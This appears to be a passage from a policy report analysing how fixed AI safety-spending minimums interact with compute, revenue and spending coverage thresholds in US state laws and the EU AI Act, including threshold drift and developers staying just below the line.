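Raising the minimum in line with inflation would barely slow the fall in its relative burden on AI budgets. If budgets grow by a factor of g each year and inflation is i, the burden falls by a factor of g ÷ (1 + i) each year. With g at 3.5 and inflation at 3%, that factor is 3.4, and the burden takes 6.8 months to halve instead of 6.6, a difference of about five days.

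Revising the minimum for inflation every five years would do even less between revisions. If the large developer's budget grows 1.7-fold a year, the slower rate that chip sales suggest, it will be 14 times as large after five years. The minimum would by then have fallen from 0.1% of the budget to 0.007%. Adjusting it for 3% annual inflation would raise it from $20 million to $23.2 million, or 0.008% of the budget.

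Choosing a different price index wouldn't solve the problem. Tying the minimum to the price of AI capability would make it worse, because a 13-fold fall in that price would reduce $20 million to about $1.5 million in a year. That would make sense if the aim were to buy the same amount of automated testing every year. To preserve the minimum's share of the budget, the regulator would have to tie it to budgets, which would effectively make it a percentage. Tying it to risk would require a measure of risk that nobody has yet.

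### When a minimum is only meant to catch neglect

Defenders of a fixed minimum can reply that its share of the largest budgets doesn't matter, because its purpose is to catch a developer that does almost nothing. On this view, other rules or the companies' own interests must determine how much the leaders do.

The numbers partly support this reply. If the small developer would voluntarily spend 5% of its budget on safety, the rule would stop requiring extra spending once that budget reached $400 million, which would take about nine months at 2.5-fold growth. The rule would still require extra spending from a company with a $20 billion budget and no safety programme.

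The reply is strongest for work that costs the same whatever the developer's size, such as keeping a basic incident-response team. If $20 million pays for an adequate team today, it will probably pay for most of one in three years, and adjusting the amount for consumer prices would roughly keep up with salaries.

It is much weaker for testing and monitoring, which grow with a developer's models and customers. In the earlier example, this work costs the large developer $200 million a year, so the company could do a tenth of it and still meet the $20 million minimum. If its budget grew to $125 billion and its computing grew in proportion, it could do less than a sixtieth of the work and still meet the minimum.

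## How coverage thresholds limit the burden

A fixed minimum burdens the smallest developer that has to meet it most, so a legislature can limit the burden by exempting small developers. AI laws do this with a *coverage threshold*, a level of training compute, revenue or spending above which an obligation applies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Every operation costs money, so a developer that passes a high compute threshold normally has a large budget.

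Let C be the cost of the cheapest training run that passes the threshold, and let s be the share of its yearly budget that the developer spends on that run. The budget B is then at least C ÷ s, so the relative burden F ÷ B is at most

F × s ÷ C.

### The cap at 10^26 operations

California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the threshold would cost about $139 million.

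If the developer spends a fifth of its budget on the run, its budget is at least $694 million, and a $20 million minimum is at most 2.9% of that budget. The small developer from the running example, with a budget of $200 million, would spend $40 million on its largest run. That buys 2.9 × 10^25 operations, so the developer is exempt from a rule that would otherwise require it to spend 10% of its budget on safety.

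Newer chips alone don't change the result much, because a faster chip also costs more to rent. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic saves more, because it roughly doubles the speed of either chip. The three state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The B200 prices in the table are round assumptions, since rents vary with the supplier and contract length.

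| Chip and arithmetic | Useful operations a second | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Highest burden of a $20 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $139 million | 2.9% |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | $4 | $123 million | 3.2% |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | $4 | $62 million | 6.5% |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | $6 | $93 million | 4.3% |

The burden depends just as much on s, the share of its budget that a company spends on one run. At the H100 price, the burden could reach 14.4% for a company that spends its entire budget on the run, 7.2% for one that spends half, and 1.4% for one that spends a tenth.

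The cap can fail in two ways. First, California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one three years ago and has since cut its research budget to $100 million is still a frontier developer. A $20 million minimum would take 20% of that budget. Second, a developer that gets free computing from a government or a partner can pass 10^26 operations without the budget assumed in the formula.

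A third possible gap concerns companies that adapt someone else's model. The laws count computing power from the original training run as well as later modifications, so a startup could download a model trained with 10^26 operations, spend $1 million adapting it, and appear to have a frontier model. California and New York seem to prevent this by requiring that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The shorter Illinois definition probably has the same effect.

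### A lower line in the European Union

The EU's main threshold is ten times lower. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the AI Act's safety requirements bind every frontier company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

| Law and class of developer | Compute test | Revenue test | Highest burden of a $20 million minimum |
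|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developer | More than 10^26 | None | 2.9% of the research budget |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | 2.9% of the research budget and 4% of revenue |
| EU: developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | At least 10^25 | None | 29% of the research budget |

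The last column uses the H100 price and an s of one fifth. None of these laws contains a $20 million minimum, but the comparison shows how expensive a duty each threshold could support. At the EU threshold, the cheapest run costs about $14 million and the smallest covered budget is about $69 million. A $1 million task required at that threshold would take at most 1.4% of any covered developer's budget, but a $20 million task would be ruinous for some. CSIS notes that the Act also imposes documentation and copyright duties starting at 10^23 operations. A run of that size costs about $139,000, so those duties need to be very cheap.

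The EU also gives its regulator more discretion. The AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, which brings the full set of duties. The Act lists other criteria, including parameter count, dataset size, estimated training cost, test results, and market reach, such as at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the office to models that the numerical thresholds miss.

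That flexibility weakens the cap, because a designated developer can have a budget of any size and C no longer limits its burden. If the EU adopted a fixed minimum, the smallest designated companies would have to rely on the regulator to take their resources into account.

### New York has no $100 million cost test

Law firms' summaries differ on whether New York has a third test, based on computing costs. In National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker wrote that, in addition to applying the 10^26 and $500 million tests, the law would cover only models with computing costs above $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mention no such condition.

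The statute supports the second account. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier model by its training operations alone and a large frontier developer by its revenue. Neither definition includes the cost of computing.

The difference arose because Jones Walker published its account on 2 January 2026, six days before the amending bill was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original act, which included a cost test, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Jones Walker expected the amendment to replace only part of the old definition and to keep the provision on distilled models. Instead, the bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and substituted a new one that drops the old provision on distilled models. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

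### How the revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million

New York took its revenue test from California, whose test changed several times. The vetoed SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In early July 2025, its successor, SB 53, had only the compute test.

The working group that Governor Newsom convened after the veto advised against relying too heavily on training compute, and thought a compute threshold might work best as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, cites this advice in support of a second test, yearly gross revenue above $100 million. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add this test to avoid placing "undue burdens on smaller startups".

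The analysis credits the figure to Anthropic, which had used it nine days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules. So a company the law was likely to cover had suggested the threshold, though it exempted the company's potential competitors.

The figure was $500 million by the time Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It probably changed with the Assembly's amendments of 5 September, which, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

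The role of the revenue test also changed. Under the July amendment, a developer with revenue below $100 million would have been exempt from the duties on large developers, and the bill had no lower tier. The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Every developer above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only those above the revenue threshold must also do the expensive work, such as writing and following a safety framework.

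This division of duties is sensible. Publishing a release date and a list of languages costs almost nothing, so the requirement hardly burdens startups. A framework covering ten topics has a much larger fixed cost (*a* in the earlier formula), and the law requires one only from companies with substantial sales. New York adopted the two tiers and the $500 million figure in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July.

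### What the revenue test misses

Under the revenue test, a $20 million minimum takes at most 4% of a large frontier developer's revenue, including its affiliates' sales. The most it could take of the developer's research budget also depends on how much of its revenue the developer spends on research. Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. If a company with $500 million in revenue spent the same share, its research budget would be $300 million, and the minimum would take 6.7% of that budget.

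Revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay in an industry where investors fund much of the research. Suppose a laboratory has raised enough money to spend $2 billion a year and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The $20 million minimum would take 1% of its budget, but a rule limited to large frontier developers would exempt it if it had no revenue. An established company with $510 million in sales and a $300 million research budget would have to comply, and the minimum would take about 6.7% of that budget.

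The laws partly address this by counting the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. A laboratory with no sales therefore still counts as large if it belongs to a large technology group. But an investor without control isn't an affiliate, so an independent laboratory can raise billions of dollars from a large company and remain below the revenue threshold.

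The test also lags behind growth, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a company sold $400 million last year and sells $4 billion this year, it doesn't become a large frontier developer until next January. A fast-growing company could release several models before then.

A test based on spending would come closer to the budget in the formula. CSIS describes a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, that would cover developers that spend more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million for all their models over 12 months. It would cover the laboratory with $2 billion and no sales. Because every covered developer would spend more than $100 million, a $20 million minimum could not exceed 20% of its budget, and the share would usually be lower because developers also pay for salaries and other research. But regulators would have to check computing costs, which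 are harder to verify than revenue because of the accounting problems that Casper and colleagues describe.

### How cheaper computing lowers the line

A compute threshold covers smaller developers each year as computing gets cheaper. If rental prices fall in line with the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, the cost of 10^26 operations drops by about a third a year, and the cap on the relative burden doubles every 21 months.

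| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest covered budget | Highest burden of a $20 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | $694 million | 2.9% |
| 1 | $93 million | $466 million | 4.3% |
| 2 | $63 million | $313 million | 6.4% |
| 3 | $42 million | $210 million | 9.5% |
| 5 | $19 million | $95 million | 21% |

After a little over three years, the compute threshold would cover the small developer even if its budget stayed at $200 million. A chip shortage could delay this by keeping rental prices high, and a wider switch to 8-bit training could make it happen sooner.

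A cost test would prevent most of this drift. Under SB 1047's $100 million condition, a run whose cost fell below that amount would no longer have counted, however many operations it used. With s at one fifth, that limits the burden to 4% for as long as the law stands. New York gave up this protection when it dropped its own cost test, but for the heavier duties, the revenue test substitutes for it. If companies near the revenue threshold spend 60% of their revenue on research, then after about two years the revenue test limits the burden more tightly than the compute test does. A fixed minimum that applied to every frontier developer, including those without sales, would not have the revenue test's limit.

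A compute threshold can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) found only two models above 10^23 operations in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and at least 127 by October 2024, plus another 94 that probably qualified. A threshold of 10^23 operations, set in 2017 to cover only frontier models, would have covered quite ordinary ones seven years later.

### Thirty models by 2027, or three

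A widely used projection from Epoch AI suggests that the same thing will happen to the 10^26 threshold. In June 2025, Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It extrapolated from a single model, Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

The projection depends on three inputs: how fast investment in the largest training run grows, how many models developers release each year, and how many of those come close to the largest run. Epoch AI also varied these inputs to produce a conservative and an aggressive scenario. It counted only notable, publicly announced models that involve a new training run and whose compute it could estimate, so the number of models legally covered could be higher.

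The recorded count so far is much lower. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's tracker listed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Unless the tracker gained 27 more by the end of the year, the projection was far too high for the kind of model it was meant to count.

More than three models may be above the legal line, because developers often keep their training compute secret and the count leaves out models with no public estimate. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 5-fold a year, frontier training compute would have gone from 10^26 operations in February 2025 to about 2 × 10^27 by December 2026, or 19 times the legal line. It would be surprising if Anthropic and Google had released no model above 10^26 by now. CSIS concludes that the revenue and compute tests would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but it relies on public estimates, and the laws apply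 whether or not an outsider can estimate a model's compute.

Counts of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations also vary. CSIS reports around 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26, which brings the total above the EU's threshold to about 18. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. It looked beyond models with published compute, using test scores, user preferences and developers' computing resources to find candidates, so some of the difference may come from how thoroughly each organization searched.

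Another forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), modelled how future releases would be distributed by training compute and counted those above each compute threshold. It projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Its main source is Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, so it does not independently confirm Epoch AI's projection, and missing estimates could distort both.

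For a yearly fixed minimum, the number of developers matters more than the number of models. The three models on the tracker come from two companies, and 200 models might come from 30 companies. In 2027, New York will begin publishing a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which should provide better information. The list will omit companies below the revenue line, which are the most exposed to drift.

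### Who can update the definitions

All three states provide for some review of their laws, but none clearly lets a regulator move the thresholds without the legislature.

| Jurisdiction | Who reviews the definitions | First review | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Recommend changes to the legislature |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2028, yearly | Recommend changes and adopt rules to implement the act |
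| Illinois | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general | By 1 January 2029, then yearly | Recommend changes to the legislature |
| EU | European AI Office | No fixed date | Designate models below the line and waive duties above it |

California's instructions are the most specific. The department must consider whether the definitions still capture models at the frontier and developers with ample resources. It must also favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Training compute and revenue meet those criteria quite well, so the department may be reluctant to recommend anything more complicated.

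An earlier version of the bill would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Adding poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier would still have required a new law, even if they turned out to be dangerous. The enacted version replaced this power with recommendations.

New York's office can adopt rules "as needed" and may consider new reporting requirements. But the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds are in the statute itself, so a rule that changed them would be open to legal challenge. In Illinois, the general duty to recommend "updates to this Act, if any" covers the definitions, though it doesn't mention them.

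A yearly recommendation is an improvement on the truck insurance minimum of 1980, which had none, but it may still come too late. If costs keep falling at the present rate, 10^26 operations will cost about $61 million when the first Illinois report falls due in January 2029, and the cap on the burden of a $20 million minimum will have risen to 6.6%. The legislature would then need time to act. The EU can respond faster by waiving the duties for a small developer that crosses the threshold, but a company can't budget around a waiver it might not get.

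### The gap among covered developers

A coverage threshold exempts the developers for whom the fixed minimum would take the largest share of their budgets, but it doesn't change the share for those still covered. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the minimum takes 2.9% of the smallest covered developer's budget and 0.1% of the large developer's $20 billion budget, a ratio of 29 to 1. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would raise the smallest covered budget to $6.9 billion and cut the ratio to about 3 to 1, but it would also exempt the medium developer, which could easily afford the cost on its $2 billion budget. Any exemption also gives companies near the threshold a reason to stay below it, and leaves out some developers with dangerous models.

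The threshold does not affect the largest developer's burden, which is F ÷ B wherever the threshold is set. In the earlier example, that burden falls from 0.1% to 0.016% in two years. Over the same period, cheaper computing raises the highest burden under the compute test from 2.9% to 6.4%, so it goes from 29 times the largest developer's burden to about 400 times.

A higher threshold allows a higher minimum. With a threshold of 10^27 operations, a legislature could set the minimum at $200 million a year without requiring any covered developer to spend more than 2.9% of its budget, and the large developer would spend 1%. But the large developer's share would shrink just as fast, to 0.16% after two years, unless the legislature raised the minimum again.

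## Developers below the threshold

A developer near a coverage threshold can deliberately stay below it to avoid the $20 million minimum. Another can build a highly capable model without using enough computing power to be covered.

### The jump in cost at the line

At the H100 price used earlier, a developer that raises its largest training run from 0.99 × 10^26 operations to 1.01 × 10^26 spends another $2.8 million on computing. If a $20 million safety minimum starts at 10^26, the developer must also spend $20 million on safety. Economists call such a jump in required spending a *notch*.

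A developer that would otherwise have built a model slightly above the threshold loses little profit by stopping just below it. Near the most profitable size, a slightly smaller model brings in slightly less revenue but also costs slightly less to train, so profit hardly changes. A developer that wants a much larger model would give up far more. A marginal firm between these two earns the same profit whether it stops just below the threshold or builds its preferred size and pays for the required safety spending. Firms that would have built models above the threshold but smaller than the marginal firm's preferred size stop just below the threshold instead.

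When firms stay below a threshold to avoid the cost of a rule, a chart of firms by size shows *bunching*, an excess of firms just below the line and a gap just above it. If the jump in cost is bigger, firms that would otherwise be further above the line also stay below it, so economists can use the size of the excess to estimate what firms think the rule costs them.

### American companies that avoid an audit

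The best-studied example is Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a rule much like the Illinois audit duty. Congress passed the act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission let companies with a *public float* below $75 million postpone compliance, and in 2010 Congress made their exemption permanent. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by managers, directors or other large shareholders.

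Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, used a computer script to extract the public float from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. This gave 160,988 yearly observations, of which 21,848 were between $50 million and $150 million. Dharmapala grouped these into $1 million steps and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the range from $66 million to $83 million. The curve estimated how many companies would fall in that range if the threshold had no effect.

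Before the law, companies did not bunch below $75 million. From 2003 onwards, there were 1,591 observations between $66 million and $75 million, 257 more than the 1,334 the curve predicted. The curve predicted about 148 observations for each $1 million step, so the excess was equal to about 1.7 steps. Under the method's assumptions, this means that companies around the threshold reduced their float by an average of $1.7 million. Many stopped at about $70 million, probably because a rise in the share price on the measuring day could have pushed them over the threshold.

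With some further assumptions, Dharmapala converts this into a compliance cost of roughly $4 million to $6 million per company, net of any benefit from more trustworthy accounts. This is the present value of the cost over the few years a company might expect to stay below the line. For a company right at the line, it equals 5% to 8% of its float.

The estimate has weaknesses. Only 69 observations were missing above the line, far fewer than the 257 extra ones below it. When Dharmapala used the pattern from before the law as the comparison, the two numbers nearly matched, at 180 and 182, but the average reduction fell to $1.2 million. Crossing the line also brought earlier filing deadlines and, in some years, other duties, so the audit may not account for the whole cost.

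In a second study, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) examined three thresholds. For each, they compared the distribution of firms' public floats in years when the threshold applied with the distribution in years when it didn't. They estimated how large the marginal firm would have been without the rule, then calculated what it cost that firm to shrink. Companies got below the threshold mainly by borrowing more and issuing or keeping less equity, so the cost of shrinking comes from carrying too much debt.

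| Line | What a company faces above it | Marginal firm's float without the rule | Net cost per year | Present value as a share of that float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 | 1.4% |
| $75 million | Audit of internal controls, earlier filing | $95 million | $122,000 | 1.8% |
| $700 million | Loss of several exemptions for newly listed companies | $838 million | $713,000 | 1.2% |

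The last column shows the costs discounted at 7%, assuming they continue forever. These figures match the range of 1.2% to 1.8% of market value in the published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024).

At the $75 million threshold, the present value of the cost is about $1.7 million, compared with Dharmapala's $4 million to $6 million, so the cost of even this much-studied audit is uncertain by a factor of two or three. In a government survey, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year, about four times the $122,000 that Ewens and colleagues inferred from companies' behaviour. The survey figure leaves out the benefits of compliance, which explains some of the difference, but companies may also exaggerate in the hope of lighter rules. A legislature should be cautious about AI developers' own estimates of audit costs for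 the same reasons.

The costs led companies to rearrange their finances, but they explain little of the decline in new stock market listings. American exchanges had more than 8,000 listed companies in the 1990s and have about 4,000 today. Columbia Business School, where two of the economists work, reports that regulatory costs account for only 7.3% of the decline in new listings. The 2022 version gives 7.4%, based on a simulation in which removing all the estimated costs would have raised a start-up's yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. Removing Sarbanes-Oxley alone would have raised it only to 0.96%, because many candidates were small enough to be exempt.

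So a size exemption can lead firms near the threshold to noticeably avoid crossing it, while keeping the rule's effect on the wider market small. But this finding is about decisions to sell shares to the public, not decisions to start a company.

### Would an AI developer give up scale to save $20 million?

A company can get below $75 million by borrowing and paying out cash, and Ewens and colleagues found no sign that companies cut investment to get there. But an AI developer that wants to stay below 10^26 operations has to train a smaller model, unless it can make up for the missing computing power some other way.

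To see how much that would cost, suppose that what a model earns, before its training cost, rises with the square root of the amount spent on training, so four times the spending doubles the earnings. Let X be the cost of the run the developer would choose without the rule. With these assumptions, a run that costs Y makes a profit of

2√(X × Y) − Y,

which is highest when Y = X. If L is the cost of a run at the line, stopping there reduces the profit by

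(√X − √L)².

The developer stops at the line if this loss is smaller than the cost of being covered. With L at $139 million, the results are:

| Preferred run | Its cost | Profit lost by stopping at 10^26 | Saved by stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $167 million | $1.3 million | $20 million | Stop |
| 1.9 × 10^26 | $264 million | $20 million | $20 million | Either |
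| 2 × 10^27 | $2.8 billion | $1.7 billion | $20 million | Cross |

A developer that wants a model just above the threshold would stay below it to avoid the required safety spending, while one that wants a model 20 times the threshold size would lose about $84 for every dollar it saved that way. In this example, a developer would break even on staying below if it wanted a model almost twice the threshold size. The break-even size would be closer to the threshold if customers strongly preferred the best model available, because even a slightly weaker model could then lose a lot of business.

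The saving is also smaller than $20 million for a developer that would do safety work anyway. At the $694 million budget calculated earlier, a developer that voluntarily spends 5%, or $35 million, on safety saves only the cost of proving that it did so. If that proof costs $1 million, the developer would shrink its run to stay below the threshold only when its preferred run was below about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A developer that would otherwise spend almost nothing on safety saves nearly the full $20 million, so the companies that the minimum is meant to catch have the strongest reason to stay below the threshold.

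Few developers would stay below the threshold for long. If the cost of the preferred run grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have recently, it would rise from $139 million to $264 million in about six months. Dharmapala found that a company with a float just below $75 million still had a 52% chance of crossing that line within five years under the law, compared with 61% before it. Developers could delay longer because crossing is hard to undo. A company that passed $75 million stayed covered until its float fell below $50 million, and California's law covers any developer that "has trained" a frontier model.

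Developers have a similar choice at the $500 million revenue threshold. If a company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it gains by turning away up to $40 million of business to avoid a $20 million cost. A company that expects to sell $510 million might turn away enough business to stay below the threshold, or delay a contract from December to January. A company that expects to sell $5 billion would have to give up $2.25 billion of profit to get below it.

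All of this is calculated rather than observed, because nobody could yet measure bunching among AI developers. Dharmapala considered more than 20,000 observations a rather small sample for the method, and only a handful of developers are near 10^26 operations.

### Four substitutes for training compute

The calculation assumes that a developer below the threshold has to accept a weaker model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that this is less and less true. A developer has at least four ways to make a model more capable without a correspondingly large training run.

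A better algorithm can let a developer train a more capable model while staying below a threshold set in operations. If a new design learns as much from one operation as the old design did from 2.5, a run of 10^26 operations produces a model that would once have needed 2.5 × 10^26. A law that counts only operations treats the two designs alike. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the gain in training efficiency at nearly 2.5-fold for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

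Distillation can also keep a developer below the threshold, because the new model learns from the answers of a teacher that took far more computing to train. DeepSeek-V3's $6 million budget, which excludes the cost of training its teacher, would buy about 4 × 10^24 operations at the H100 price, or 4% of the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators will find it hard to settle several questions about what counts towards a model's total, including whether to count the computing that generates its training data and how to treat failed runs that restart from an earlier checkpoint and models that keep learning after release. A developer near the threshold can choose the answers that give the lowest total, and so avoid the rule without making its model smaller.

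A developer can also take an existing model and train it further. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, three months after K3, and it outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot was improving its own model, but anyone with enough chips can further train a model whose weights are published. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such modifications can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

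The fourth substitute is more computing when the model is used. A model does better on many tasks if it works through the problem at length than if it answers at once. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this approach standard. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the threshold in California's SB 1047.

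Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software. If the attempts are independent and the user can check each one, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The user pays for those attempts, and none of the computing counts as training.

### How capable the exempt models may be

Kimi K3 shows how far a developer might get while staying below 10^26 operations, though Moonshot hasn't published the model's training compute. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to 华尔街见闻. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10^11 operations per token for K3. Moonshot would have had to train it on 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Training on 40 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter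 of the American threshold, and would cost about $35 million at the H100 price.

Moonshot's likely supply of chips also suggests a total below the threshold. 华尔街见闻 estimates that Moonshot had thousands of chips of about the H100's generation but no large installation of newer ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 H100s would take 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. Moonshot could have used more chips or run them faster with 8-bit arithmetic, and any training after the main run adds to the total. K3 was still probably below the threshold, but only Moonshot knows the actual total.

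The models built this way are close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

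These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. A short lag also doesn't prove that a model was cheap to develop, since a developer can publish the weights of an expensive one.

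A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the same model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A six-month lag gives defenders some time to prepare with better models, but it doesn't make such an ability harmless. If an ability justified safety work when a leading developer first achieved it, a developer that spends less and reaches it half a year later needs a good reason to skip that work.

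An operations test can also miss large companies. Amazon's Ergo model has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to an entry Raschka links to. By the same rule of thumb, Amazon would have had to train it on about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If Ergo were Amazon's largest model, the company wouldn't be a frontier developer under the three state laws, even though its revenue is far above $500 million.

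### What happens if the line moves down

A legislature could respond by lowering the compute threshold, but that would bring back the burden on small developers. The table uses the earlier assumptions, with a fifth of the budget going to the largest run.

| Compute threshold | Cost of a run at the line | Smallest covered budget | Highest burden of a $20 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $139 million | $694 million | 2.9% |
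| 2.5 × 10^25, enough to cover K3 if it used 40 trillion tokens | $35 million | $174 million | 11.5% |
| 4.3 × 10^24, what DeepSeek-V3's $6 million would buy | $6 million | $30 million | 67% |

The middle threshold would cover the small developer from the running example, whose largest training run uses 2.9 × 10^25 operations, and the required spending would take 10% of its budget. The lowest threshold would put a developer with a $30 million budget out of business. Many of the companies it covered would have ordinary models, since a cheap run can produce a weak model as easily as a strong one.

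Keeping the threshold at 10^26 avoids this but leaves capable developers exempt. It also gives them a cost advantage over covered competitors, and in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, entrants can catch up because they face a lighter standard. Lowering the threshold once would not solve the problem, because further efficiency gains would let developers reach the same capability below the new threshold.

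The dilemma is most acute for companies that modify other developers' models. Williams and colleagues describe these companies as numerous, diverse and often without the information needed to assess the risks. A uniform duty would fall mostly on firms that had done nothing dangerous. Williams and colleagues expect regulators will have to make the original developers guard against harmful modifications, and would reserve direct rules for modifiers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This works better when the original developer controls access to the model, because once the weights are public, the developer can no longer stop a modification or withdraw the model.

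### Covering companies by their research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding which developers a law covers by their spending rather than the properties of their models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that a law could instead count only spending on computing or combine a spending test with a compute test.

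A threshold based on past or planned yearly spending would limit the burden more reliably than a compute threshold does. However cheap computing became, a $20 million minimum could take at most 2% of a covered developer's yearly spending, unless the developer was covered because of the previous year's spending and then cut its budget. Counting planned spending would also cover a fast-growing company sooner than a test based only on last year's revenue.

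| Developer | Compute threshold of 10^26 | Research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion a year but keeps every run below 10^26 | Exempt | Covered |
| Spends $1.2 billion a year on runs below 10^26 that produce mediocre models | Exempt | Covered |
| Spends $700 million a year, a fifth of it on a run just above 10^26 | Covered | Exempt |
| Spends $200 million a year and has a highly capable model | Exempt | Exempt |

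The proposal therefore covers wealthy developers that stay below the compute threshold, whether on purpose or because they have found more efficient methods. It doesn't cover a capable developer with a small budget. A law that applied to companies meeting either test would cover the third developer in the table but still not the fourth.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap, writing that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate cheap models if dangerous abilities spread to many of them. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. Some of those dangers, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee, come from the company and not from any one model. For other developers, they suggest a separate set of company rules if only a few firms have the dangerous models, and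 heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many do. They think restrictions on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. This is a reasonable defence of company-based coverage as part of a system, but it leaves developers of cheap, capable models without a safety minimum.

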